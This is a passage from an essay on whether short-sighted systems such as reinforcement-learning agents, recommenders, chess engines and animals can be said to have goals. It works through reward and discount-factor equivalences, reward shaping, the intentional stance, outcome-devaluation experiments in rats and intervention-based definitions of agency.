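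MacDermott and colleagues accept much of the conclusion that such scores are not objective, since they warn that the result depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses. In the corridor, the observer chooses whether to ask about the immediate reward or the long-run return, but anyone who then does the calculation will find that always going left from cell 1 scores +0.69 for one and −0.69 for the other. Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions. For a short-sighted system, those assumptions have to include the horizon of the goal.

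## When short and long horizons produce the same behaviour

In the corridor, the system that discounts at γ = 0.9 goes right from every cell. A system with γ = 0 does the same if we replace the corridor's rewards with the planner's long-run action values and pay them immediately. In cell 1, moving left then earns 1 and moving right earns 8.1. In cell 2 the two moves earn 7.29 and 9, and in cell 3 they earn 8.1 and 10. Moving right earns more in every cell, so a system that considers only its next reward makes the same moves as the planner.

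An observer can therefore work out a system's horizon from its behaviour only by assuming something about its rewards. Even if the observer knows that the rewards are 1 and 10, going right from cell 1 shows only that γ is at least about 0.32. Behaviour usually narrows γ to a range like this rather than a single value. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that, for a fixed reward and a finite environment, the set of best policies changes only a finite number of times as γ rises from 0 to 1.

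### Trading rewards against horizons

The corridor is an instance of a general result. Write Q(s, a) for the long-run value of action a in situation s, calculated at whatever discount factor the planner uses. A policy is optimal for the planner exactly when it picks an action with the highest Q in every situation. Now define a one-step reward

r′(s, a) = Q(s, a)

At γ = 0, the best policies are those that pick an action with the highest r′, so they are the same policies. Any policy that is optimal over a long horizon is therefore also greedy for its own value function, meaning that it always takes the action that scores highest right now. (The theorem of MacDermott and colleagues, which turns a far-off goal into a nearer one, rests on a similar substitution.)

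The reward and the horizon have to change together. A system that received the rewards r′ but discounted at γ = 0.9 would never finish the corridor. Starting from cell 2, it would get a discounted total of about 86 by pacing between cells 2 and 3, where the rewards alternate between 9 and 8.1, but only 18 by going straight to cell 4.

We can also exchange one discount factor for another without going all the way to zero. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* attaches rewards to situations instead of moves. If V(s) is the long-run value of situation s at the original discount factor, the reward that gives the same optimal policies at a new discount factor γ′ is

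R′(s) = V(s) − γ′ × (the highest expected V that any action leads to)

Suppose the reward is 1 for being in cell 0 and 10 for being in cell 4. With a discount factor of γ = 0.1, a system in cell 1 would normally go left for the reward of 1. If we also give it rewards of 6.48, 7.2 and 8 for being in cells 1, 2 and 3, it goes right everywhere, as the planner does at γ = 0.9.

The formula also works in the other direction. A system with γ = 0.9 goes left from cell 1 if it loses 0.8 whenever it is in cell 1 or 2 and 8 whenever it is in cell 3. It evaluates the whole route to cell 4 and goes left because the losses along the way are too large, even though its behaviour looks impatient.

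The proof covers discount factors strictly between 0 and 1. It would fail at γ′ = 0, because a reward for being somewhere is the same whatever the system does next, so all actions tie. In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) prove that for runs of limited length, a substitute reward exists for any pair of discount factors, including 0 and 1. That reward may have to change during the run, because the best move can depend on how many steps remain. In the corridor, the best move from cell 1 is right when three steps remain. When two remain, cell 4 is out of reach and the best move is left.

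They also found a limit to the equivalence at γ = 0. For any γ above 0, some substitute reward ranks whole runs in the same order as their total reward, but at γ = 0 none does. For example, two runs from cell 1 can both begin with a move right, after which one continues to the 10 and the other turns back for the 1. A system that counts only the first reward has to score them equally. It would still choose correctly at each step, so the difference would show only if it had to commit to a complete plan in advance.

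Tessler and Mannor's aim was practical, since learning algorithms often become unstable when γ is close to 1. In one of their grid worlds, the agent receives −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, but only −0.5 for a step spent in a puddle. The best possible total is −6.5, but an agent trained with γ below about 0.7 stays in the puddle and gets −11. They had a second learner construct a substitute reward by comparing past runs. On a simulated hopping robot, this reward improved the undiscounted return of agents that still planned over short horizons.

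### Shaping rewards

Researchers had already studied a related exchange as a way to speed up learning. A system that rarely reaches its goal learns faster if it gets extra rewards for progress, but badly chosen extras change what it learns. A bonus of 3 for each entry into cell 3 would make a planner with γ = 0.9 pace between cells 2 and 3 for ever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids this. It starts from a potential Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each situation. A move from s to s′ earns the extra reward

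F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The system gains reward when it moves to a situation with higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. Over a whole run, the discounted extra rewards cancel in pairs. If Φ is 0 wherever a run ends, they add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation. Every policy gets the same total adjustment from a given start, so the best policy doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, may make a worse policy optimal unless we know more about the environment.

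The rewards become simple if we use the planner's values as the potential, so that Φ is 8.1, 9 and 10 in cells 1, 2 and 3.

| Cell | Long-run value, left | Long-run value, right | Shaped reward, left | Shaped reward, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8.1 | −7.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.29 | 9 | −1.71 | 0 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 10 | −1.9 | 0 |

Each shaped reward is the move's advantage, which measures how far the move falls short of the best one available. (The online chapter *Reward Shaping* derives the general result that shaping leaves advantages unchanged.) Moving right now gives a reward of zero and moving left always gives a negative reward, so going right is the best policy at every discount factor from 0 to 1. With these rewards, the system's behaviour in the corridor is no evidence about its horizon, even for an observer who knows the rewards exactly.

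Shaping also makes it harder to separate a system's rewards from its expectations. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two systems that learn action values by trial and error. One receives the shaping rewards, and the other instead starts with Φ(s) added to its estimate for every action in state s. Given the same experiences, both revise their estimates by the same amounts, and they choose each action with the same probability as long as their choices depend only on the differences between estimates. An observer who watched every step of their training could then not tell which system had the extra rewards and which had the adjusted initial estimates.

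### Evaluation functions and the horizon effect

Many game-playing programs rely on the fact that scoring positions well can replace looking further ahead. A typical chess engine searches some moves ahead and then scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function. A simple one counts material, with a pawn worth 1, a bishop 3 and a queen 9, and adds something for a safe king. The engine picks the move that leads to the best score, assuming that the opponent also plays well. If the evaluation function gave the true result of every position under perfect play, an engine that searched only one move ahead would never throw away a win or a draw, just as if it had searched to the end of the game.

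Real evaluation functions are imperfect, and their errors can reveal where the search stops. Suppose an engine looks only at its own move and the opponent's reply, and its bishop is trapped, so the opponent can take it next. The engine can also give check with a pawn, which the opponent has to capture. The search ends after that capture, so the engine counts the loss of a pawn (1 point) instead of a bishop (3 points), and it gives up the pawn. On the next turn the bishop is still trapped, and the engine may give up another pawn. Chess programmers call this the horizon effect, because the engine has only delayed the larger loss until just after the point where its search ends.

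A deeper search would show that the bishop will be lost anyway, so giving up pawns to delay the loss is good evidence that the engine looks only a few moves ahead. But this evidence also rests on an assumption about the engine's goal. If that goal were to keep the bishop for as many moves as possible, giving up pawns would be a sensible long-term plan. We dismiss that interpretation because we know people build chess engines to win.

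Recommenders raise the same difficulty without such visible mistakes. The far-sighted recommender described at the beginning could train a network to estimate how much each video adds to a user's viewing over the following month, and then show the video with the highest score. The click recommender also shows the highest-scoring video. Neither looks ahead when it chooses, and they differ only in what their scores estimate.

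### How much look-ahead good estimates save

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a system can shorten its horizon when its estimates are only roughly right. They call a guess at the long-run value of each situation a heuristic, h, and change both the reward and the discount factor:

new reward = r + (1 − λ)γ × (expected h of the next situation)

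new discount factor = λγ

The setting λ ranges from 0 to 1, and the problem is unchanged at λ = 1. At λ = 0, only one step counts, and if h equals the true value function, the new reward is the planner's action value, as in the corridor.

If h is never wrong by more than ε, apart from any constant error, then the loss from using it is at most ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.9, a system that looks only one step ahead could lose up to 100ε, while with λ = 0.5 the limit is about 30ε. These are worst cases, and it usually matters more whether h ranks situations in the right order. In the corridor, a one-step system with γ = 0.9 in the reward formula makes all the same moves as the planner if h rates cell 3 above cell 1 and gives cell 2 any value between about 1.11 and 11.1 (the true value is 9).

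Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of ten cells in which the best policy at γ = 0.9 is always to go right. Halving the discount factor without a heuristic produced a very short-sighted policy. With the values of a random policy as the heuristic, the system did as well as the far-sighted one when λ was at or below 0.5. The values of a short-sighted policy worked less well as a heuristic, even though that policy earned more from the starting cell than the random one did. The random policy's values rose in the same direction as the true values.

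Random play is a good guide in many other environments. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) analysed 155 environments without chance events, taken from Atari games, another set of video games and small grid worlds. For each action, they calculated the average return if the system acted at random afterwards. Always taking the action with the highest average was optimal in 104 environments, about two-thirds. The same is true in the corridor, where going right and then moving at random is worth about 3.7, 6.2 and 10 in the three cells, and going left and then moving at random is worth about 1, 2.1 and 3.7.

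This property also helped predict where training works. It held in 80 of the 95 environments where PPO, a standard learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps, but in only 24 of the 60 where PPO failed to.

When one step is not enough, a system can search every sequence of k actions and then continue each one at random m times to estimate its value. Laidlaw and colleagues define the effective horizon as the smallest value of

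k + log_A m

that finds an optimal policy at least half the time, where A is the number of available actions. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions here, it is at most 10.2. Learning algorithms solved this task in under 1.5 million steps, while the worst case for a task of that length is about 10²⁵. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) takes the idea to environments with chance events.

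In Freeway a full search of one action is enough, which accounts for 1 of the effective horizon of 10.2. The remaining 9.2 allows for up to 3^9.2, or about 25,000, random continuations of each action, and these run to the end of the task. The 10.2 is therefore not the number of steps that the system looks ahead. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a case in which all the rewards arrive at the end and the effective horizon is still short, because random continuations reach the late rewards. A rival measure that ignores everything beyond a fixed planning window typically mispredicted PPO's learning time by a factor of about 110,000, compared with 31 for the effective horizon. So a short search often suffices because the estimates at its end carry information about the distant future.

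### Every system is optimal for something

All these exchanges leave the environment unchanged. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) also lets the system's supposed beliefs vary. It represents a system only by its policy, which can depend on all past inputs and outputs. To interpret the system, it pairs the policy with an imagined environment that at some steps also produces a success signal, which the system cannot see. The policy is optimal if no other policy makes at least one success more likely. The imagined environment represents the system's beliefs, and the success signal represents its goal. The interpretation does not use the real environment.

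On these terms every system has a goal, even Dennett's lectern, because any behaviour is optimal if success occurs at the first step whatever the system does. McGregor and colleagues therefore also consider a stricter condition, that the system's behaviour be the only optimal behaviour for some imagined environment. They prove that a system meets this condition if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random.

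The first half of the proof covers systems that sometimes choose at random. Such a system is a mixture of deterministic systems. If the mixture is optimal, so are the deterministic systems in it, and therefore it cannot be the only optimum. The second half covers deterministic systems, for which we can adapt the version of Shah's utility function that stops adding utility at the first departure from the policy. Each step that follows the policy gives an even chance of success, and the first departure ends all further chances. A system that never departs is then certain to succeed eventually, while one that first departs at its fourth step has had three chances and succeeds with probability 7/8.

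Watching the system for longer doesn't eliminate these interpretations. McGregor and colleagues show that if a system is optimal for some imagined environment, then after further inputs and outputs it is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule but also assumes that success has not happened yet. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the first step succeeded and led to a place where action A would bring success again. Otherwise, it failed and led to a place where only action B would work. The system can't tell which place it is in, but it should choose B because a second success adds nothing.

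The results change for systems with limited memory. Suppose a driver must take the second exit on a road but cannot remember whether she has passed the first. She will always fail if her policy is to leave at every exit or to drive past every exit, but she will succeed a quarter of the time if she tosses a coin at each one. Tossing a coin is the only optimal policy for a driver without memory. McGregor and colleagues use a version of this problem, known as the absent-minded driver, to show that a random policy can be uniquely optimal among systems that share a limitation.

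The theorem separates fixed behaviour from random behaviour, regardless of the system's horizon. The planner that always goes right is uniquely optimal for some imagined environment. So is the original γ = 0 system if it always breaks its tie in cell 2 the same way, but not if it breaks the tie at random.

The result refutes the idea that being optimal for some goal, under some beliefs, marks out a special class of systems. McGregor and colleagues also regard it as a challenge to methods such as Orseau and colleagues' test for agents and devices, but that test compares predictions, and a possible explanation may still predict very badly. McGregor and colleagues' theorems show that many attributions are possible, but they admit that their framework has no way to rank one above another, and that it omits Dennett's point that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than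 for others. They also doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying it believes it must do exactly what it does or fail.

### What could break the tie

One way to choose between attributions is to prefer the simplest. For the system that always goes right in this one corridor, that favours short-sightedness, or even the plain rule "go right". Many one-step rewards produce its behaviour, and the simplest gives 1 for any move right and 0 for any move left. This is shorter than the planner's description, which needs two rewards and a discount factor. The one-step description that we built from the system's action values is longer than the planner's because it needs six rewards.

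The planner's description becomes simpler than the one-step description when it has to cover many corridors. Suppose the payments are *a* at the left end and *b* at the right, and change from run to run. "Maximise the payment, discounted at 0.9" implies that the system will go right from cell 1 when 0.81*b* exceeds *a*, from cell 2 when *b* exceeds *a*, and from cell 3 when *b* exceeds 0.81*a*. A one-step description needs either a new set of rewards for each pair of payments or a formula that rewards each move by the discounted payment it leads to, which repeats the planner's calculation.

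Simplicity helps less with the original γ = 0 system. Like the observer who modelled every agent at γ = 0.9, we can explain its moves by supposing that it is far-sighted and values both ends equally. This also predicts its indifference in cell 2. Rewards of 1 and 10 with γ = 0 are as simple to describe as rewards of 1 and 1 with γ = 0.9. If we already know that the rewards are 1 and 10, we can prefer the first description, but because of that knowledge rather than its simplicity.

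Such descriptions can predict different behaviour once the environment changes. If we add one more cell to the middle of the corridor, a system with γ = 0 is indifferent in both middle cells, while a far-sighted system that values both ends equally heads for the nearer end. The substitute rewards in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* may no longer produce the same behaviour after such a change, because the formula for R′ depends on where each action leads.

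Examining a system's internal states as well as its actions can exclude some interpretations that behaviour alone would allow. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) require each internal state to correspond to a set of beliefs, those beliefs to change according to Bayes' rule as inputs arrive, and the actions to be the best ones given the beliefs and the goal. Checking this requires full knowledge of how the system works, which they call a strong assumption, and more than one interpretation may still fit.

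Inspecting the two systems that go right everywhere may not be enough to tell them apart. An engineer who opened either one might find the same table of six numbers and the same instruction to pick the larger number in each cell. In one system, the 8.1 for moving right from cell 1 is the reward for that move. In the other, it is a forecast of the reward of 10 in cell 4, discounted for two steps of delay. To tell which it is, the engineer would have to know where the number came from, or whether it would fall if the reward in cell 4 fell.

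## Goals as dispositions to adapt

The engineer could find out what the stored 8.1 stands for by removing the reward of 10 and checking whether the number falls once the system has had a chance to learn of the change. A dispositional account of goals relies on tests like this. On this account, a system has a goal if it is disposed, across a range of circumstances, to do what would bring something about, given its information.

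Philosophers developed the idea as a theory of desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives a simple version, in which Janet wants a yellow mango if she is disposed to act so as to get one, even on a day when she has none and can't face going to the shops. But this version counts some things people don't want as desires. A woman with a stutter is disposed to act so as to stutter, but she doesn't want to. Michael Smith's version adds belief, so that wanting something means being disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Janet would try the fridge, the shop or a friend. The woman doesn't look for ways to stutter, so this version doesn't count stuttering as something she wants.

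Robert Stalnaker gives a similar definition, which *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018) quotes from a paper by Graham Oddie. A person wants something if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if her beliefs were true. The two-move searcher doesn't know that the 10 is within reach when it goes left from cell 1, so the condition about beliefs lets us say that it still wants the 10, as we could from the intentional stance.

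Oddie objects with the case of Radioman, a man with a chip in his brain, planted by a demon, that makes him turn on a radio whenever he believes he can turn on one within reach. Radioman fits the definition, but it sounds odd to say that he wants the radios on. He is also short-sighted, since the chip works only on radios within reach and nothing in the story suggests that he would cross a room or buy batteries. A defender can say that he has a very limited goal, turning on the radio in front of him, without the feelings that usually come with a desire. Oddie thinks that wanting something involves its appearing good. But rats seem to want to get away from cats, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they don't seem to represent anything as good. A notion of goals that requires neither feelings nor seeing something as good is probably enough for asking whether a recommender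 has a goal.

Another objection is that the theory leaves out some desires. People can wish they had never been born without being disposed to do anything about it. This suggests that the theory works better for goals than for desires in general, because a goal is something to pursue.

On Dennett's view, a system has a goal because assuming the goal makes its behaviour easier to predict than a description of its design does, though he would agree that there are objective facts about how the system behaves. A system can have a disposition to adapt even if describing it that way doesn't help anyone predict its behaviour. For example, describing the three-cell corridor system with γ = 0 as a reward-seeker doesn't make it easier to predict, but whether it would go right from cell 1 as soon as entering cell 0 carried a penalty is a fact about the system, regardless of whether anyone wants to predict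 it.

### A fixed end and a variable path

William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) describes a behavioural test for having an end, in a passage that The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* reproduces. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go round it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if a wall stands between them, he climbs it or finds another way. James concludes that "with the lover it is the end which is fixed", while the path can vary indefinitely.

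His second pair of examples is a stream of air bubbles and a frog, both at the bottom of a container of water with an upside-down jar above them. The bubbles rise and stay trapped under the jar. The frog also swims straight up at first, but when it meets the glass it explores restlessly until it has gone down and around the rim. Romeo can presumably see the wall and plan a way over it, but the frog only has to keep trying new directions until it can breathe. A system can therefore vary its path to a fixed end without looking ahead.

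In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow explicitly separate purpose from foresight. They call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its orderly movement leads to no final condition. They then ask whether the object uses negative feedback, meaning that its remaining distance from the goal controls what it does next. They divide feedback behaviour into predictive and non-predictive kinds only after that.

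"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" counts behaviour as purposeful whether or not it involves prediction. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, and according to the paper there is no evidence that it predicts where a moving source will be. A bloodhound on a trail doesn't predict either. A cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be, and throwing a stone at a moving target requires predicting two paths. This position is notable because the paper, according to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

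Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that their definition of purpose is vague, since it depends on what we can interpret as directed at a goal. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom whenever someone pushes it, as if it were correcting an error. They can exclude the marble because they require the object to supply its own energy. But a thermostat connected to a boiler meets their definition, and so does any device that corrects one kind of error in one way. To find out what goal a system is pursuing, an experimenter has to change more than the system's distance from that goal.

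### Making the outcome worthless

A rat may press a lever for food because it expects the food and wants it, which psychologists call a goal-directed action, or because pressing has become automatic, which they call a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes a goal-directed action as apparently performed with a representation of the goal in memory, and a habit as performed without that representation, though it may eventually lead to the goal.

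The two look the same as long as the rat still wants the food. Researchers separate them with outcome devaluation. They make the food unattractive, then let the rat press the lever without delivering any food, so it can't learn from new results. If it presses less, it must be combining what it knows about the lever with what it has learned about the food.

In the first experiment to use poisoning for this purpose, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then gave the rats pellets and injections of lithium chloride, which made them ill. Some rats got the injection after eating pellets, while others got the two at separate times. In a test with no pellets, the rats that had learned to associate the pellets with illness pressed the lever less than the others.

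In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) used the method to compare an action close to the reward with an earlier one. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence. Half pressed a lever and then pulled a chain, and the other half did the reverse. After 15 sessions with water as the reward, the rats had a 30-minute session with sugar solution. Eight rats received the injection immediately afterwards, and eight received it six hours later, a delay that earlier work had shown was too long for the injection to devalue the sugar.

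The two groups had behaved alike during the sugar session. The rats about to get the immediate injection averaged 5.8 first actions and 6.9 second actions a minute, compared with 5.5 and 6.5 in the delayed group. In the next day's test, without any reward, the immediate group performed the second action significantly less than the delayed group, but the groups did not differ on the first action.

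That result makes the rats look short-sighted, because the loss of value seemed to affect only the second action, but another experiment suggests a different explanation. Every rat received the injection immediately, and half of them then tasted the sugar again before the test. The extra taste reduced the first action but made no difference to the second. It seems the rats had to discover that the sugar was now unpleasant before they could adjust the first action. Balleine and colleagues attribute the change in the second action to a Pavlovian process, a learned reaction that doesn't require knowing what the action leads to. The second action, although it changed at once, may therefore be weaker evidence of a goal than the first.

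The amount and kind of training also matter. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* summarises a long series of studies in which animals responded to devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, 13 rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session of a task in which each trial began with a lever appearing, but soon became insensitive with more training. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, published in 2026, reports that mice with limited training pressed less for a flavour they had just eaten their fill of. Dickinson thought that heavily trained animals become insensitive because they perform so steadily that they stop experiencing how changes in their behaviour change the results, not because of repetition itself.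 He concluded that the same activity can be an action or a habit, depending on the training.

### Removing the 10

We can run a devaluation test in the corridor by removing the reward of 10. A planner that recalculates its choices at γ = 0.9 goes left in every cell once it learns of the change. A system that uses the planner's stored values behaved identically before the change, but it keeps going right.

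It also takes a long time to relearn. Suppose it replaces the stored number for each move, after making it, with the reward it just received plus 0.9 times the best number in the next cell, and goes right when two numbers tie. On its first run from cell 1, it walks to cell 4, gets nothing and lowers only the number for going right from cell 3. On the second run, it paces among the three cells for 62 moves before it takes the reward of 1. Each cell's numbers depend on its neighbours' numbers, which are also out of date, so they all fall slowly together.

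Rats that have formed a habit also change their behaviour when they encounter the new outcome. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had learned to avoid sugar pellets pressed for them as much as other rats did while the experimenters delivered none, but pressed less once deliveries resumed.

We learn little about the system with γ = 0 by removing the 10. It goes left from cell 1 before and after the change, because the 10 never affected that choice. Standard devaluation experiments have the same limitation. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off* models them as a chain of two steps, in which pressing the lever and then entering the food tray earns 1 before the poisoning and −1 afterwards. The lever press brings no immediate reward in either case, so a system with γ = 0 would have no preference about pressing. The poisoning could only change its choice about whether to enter the tray. To test a short-sighted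 system fairly, we have to change something within its horizon.

### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose using this kind of experiment to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

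The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but because of ice it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, while choosing left gives 0.30. If the cheese is instead on the right only 10% of the time, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows this will choose left. It should also choose left if the cheese is still on the right 90% of the time but worse ice makes the mouse slip to the other side 75% of the time.

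The mouse's failure to respond to a change is evidence that it lacks the goal only if it could have found out about the change, perhaps over many repeated trials. The rats that needed to taste the sugar again show why this matters.

The method also distinguishes what a system pursues for its own sake from what it pursues only as a means. Suppose the cheese now turns up at random wherever the mouse goes. If the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese. We can distinguish the two systems that always go right in the corridor in the same way, by ending runs in cell 2 so that reaching it leads to no later reward. The planner will then go left from cell 1 for the reward of 1, while a one-step system that gets 8.1 just for moving right will still go right.

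The table shows how four systems would first act in cell 1 under different changes. Two recalculate their choices when they learn of a change, and the other two use stored numbers and have not yet relearned. In the last column, an experimenter has swapped the controls, so choosing "left" moves the system right.

| System | No change | 10 removed | Entering cell 0 costs 1 | Controls swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
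| Recalculates at γ = 0.9 | right | left | right | left |
| Recalculates at γ = 0 | left | left | right | right |
| Stored values from γ = 0.9 | right | right | right | right |
| Stored values from γ = 0 | left | left | left | left |

Both systems that recalculate count as agents, though they respond to different changes. Neither system with stored values responds to any change. Whether a system adapts therefore doesn't depend on how far ahead it looks.

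Kenton and colleagues accept an awkward consequence of this definition, which is that a thermostat alone is not an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would keep switching the cooler on in a cold room. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues treat a policy from reinforcement learning the same way, since a policy frozen after training generally doesn't adapt, while the training process does. If a fault made a video service play the video next to the one its click recommender chose, a recommender that was never retrained would fail the test. If its owners retrained it every night, the recommender and its training together would pass by the next day. A fixed program can still adapt if it takes in the relevant facts as it runs,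 as the minimax program does when it reads the rules.

They also argue that their definition works in cases where Orseau and colleagues' comparison of goals with fixed rules works poorly. If a system makes only one choice between two options, any description of its behaviour is already as short as it can be, but an experimenter can still see whether the choice changes. This matters for short-sighted systems because many of them make simple choices.

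The proof that the procedure identifies agents correctly assumes, among other things, that agents break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch between equally good policies for no reason. This assumption is a problem for systems with short horizons. A system with γ = 0 is indifferent between its actions whenever no reward lies within one step, as in cell 2. If it breaks those ties at random, an experimenter could mistake the resulting switches for adaptation.

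The way a system adapts can also show what it believes about causes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who treats patients with two possible diseases that an observer cannot see. The observer changes the population, for instance by curing everyone of one disease, and records how the doctor's treatment policy shifts. From enough such changes, the observer can infer how often the diseases occur together and whether one causes the other. In simulations, these inferences were fairly accurate even when the doctor adapted imperfectly. Applying this method to the recalculating system with γ = 0 would reveal only what each move leads to next, because later effects never alter its choices.

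*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) also proposes using interventions to separate systems that only appear to have goals from systems with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal. It applies the idea to simple physical systems and organisms as well as AI. The 2026 evaluation of language model agents described earlier used interventions too, altering the agent's surroundings in controlled ways.

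In *The structure of intentional action*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts define five measures of intentional action that an observer can calculate from a record of events and actions, without intervening. One is how uncertain the next action remains when the current events are known, and another is how much information past actions give about the next one. The planner that always goes right in the corridor scores zero on both, because its next action is never in doubt. They do not treat any single measure as sufficient, but the example shows how little a record may reveal when nothing in the surroundings changes, and removing the 10 once would reveal more.

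### A bacterium, a fence and a wasp

A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a new random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, so on average it moves toward higher concentrations. Its horizon is very short, because it only compares the concentration now with the concentration a moment ago.

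If an experimenter moves the source of the chemical, the bacterium heads for the new place by a new path. It passes the test of Rosenblueth and colleagues in the same way as the amoeba. It would presumably fail the test in *Discovering Agents*. If an experimenter could somehow exchange the effects of running and tumbling, the bacterium would go on following its old rule, which would no longer take it up the gradient. The bacterium is disposed to reach higher concentrations across many positions of the source, but not across changes in how its own movements work. (Whether its goal is the chemical itself or the food that the chemical usually indicates may depend on what the behaviour is for.)

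An animal that has to move away from food to get round a barrier is a harder case. For example, the food might be two squares straight ahead on a grid, with a fence directly in front of the animal that extends one square to the right and more than one square to the left. The shortest way round takes six moves, and the distance to the food, ignoring the fence, goes from 2 to 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. In this example, the animal gains 1 for each step that reduces this distance, loses 1 for each step that increases it and gets 0 for staying still.

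The running total along the detour is −1, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. An animal that looks up to four moves ahead stays at the fence, assuming it prefers to stay when the totals are equal, while one that looks at least five moves ahead takes the detour. An animal that considers the whole route but discounts later moves takes the detour only when γ is above about 0.79.

The animal's failure at the fence seems better evidence of a short horizon than of having no goal. Although it behaves there as James's iron filings do, the two differ in tests within a single step. If the animal's left and right legs responded the wrong way round, and it had learned this, it would change which leg it moved in order to get closer. The filings have no alternative ways of moving to choose from.

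Getting round the fence doesn't prove that an animal looks far ahead either. It may explore at random, like the frog. It may also have learned to score each square by walking distance, as in the stored-value equivalence, so that every step of the detour counts as progress and it only needs to consider one step at a time. Moving the fence would be a more informative test. An animal that relies on learned scores will follow the old detour or get stuck until it has updated them, while one that can see the new fence and plan will go round at once.

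A system that looks only one step ahead can pass any test of adaptation whose consequences fall within that step, if it has the relevant information. It will fail tests that require a new detour, unless it is lucky or has good estimates. Such a system can have a goal, but only one that it can pursue one step at a time.

The digger wasp fails for a different reason. In the story as philosophers usually tell it, the wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the entrance of her burrow, leaves it there while she checks inside, then comes out and pulls it in. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres during the check, she drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again, and she will repeat this many times. Her routine serves a distant result, since the cricket will feed her young after they hatch. But she doesn't adapt her next step to the change. She has already checked the burrow, so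 she could simply pull the cricket in. Her behaviour serves a more distant result than the bacterium's, but it is less flexible.

Joe Carlsmith, in a report on AI systems that might pretend to be aligned, uses "sphex-ish", after the Sphex wasp, for systems whose apparent pursuit of a goal comes from brittle rules. He thinks this is a matter of degree and that humans are probably somewhere in the middle. A bond trader with good rules of thumb may do better than one who reasons through every trade, but the same rules would fail in another market. He describes AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, as plausibly goal-directed to some extent. It adapts to some kinds of variety in ways that help it win, but it is brittle in other respects.

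### Which circumstances count

On a dispositional account, whether a myopic system has a goal seems to depend on which circumstances we include. The bacterium has the goal of reaching higher concentrations if we vary only the location of the source, but not if we also vary the effects of its movements. If we include only open water, even James's air bubbles seem to aim for the surface.

We can't avoid this by counting every possible condition. Milligan warns in *Whimsical Desires* that if the conditions for triggering a disposition are too broad, anyone with a desire trivially has a disposition to act on it, because we can always say that she would bring about what she wants if she were able to. The same reasoning would give almost any system a distant goal. For example, the recommender with γ = 0 would keep users loyal if it could look ahead and gave weight to the result, but that would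 be a different recommender.

The best reply is to accept that adaptation is relative to a range of changes, and to state the range. Ordinary dispositions are relative in the same way. A wine glass is fragile when people handle it at room temperature, and it still counts as fragile even though a strong enough blow would break a steel pan too. Once we have chosen the range, whether a system adapts within it doesn't depend on how clever the observer is or what the observer finds useful. For short-sighted systems, a sensible range includes changes to what the next action does and what its result is worth, but not changes to how far ahead the system looks. A failure to adapt outside that range shows the limits of the system's goal.

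Two people can therefore disagree about whether the click recommender has a goal without either being wrong about its behaviour. If one requires it to adapt to new users and new videos, and the other also requires it to adapt to faults in the playback system, it may have a goal by the first standard but not by the second. They would do better to say which changes the recommender adapts to than to argue about the word "goal".

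### Masks and finks

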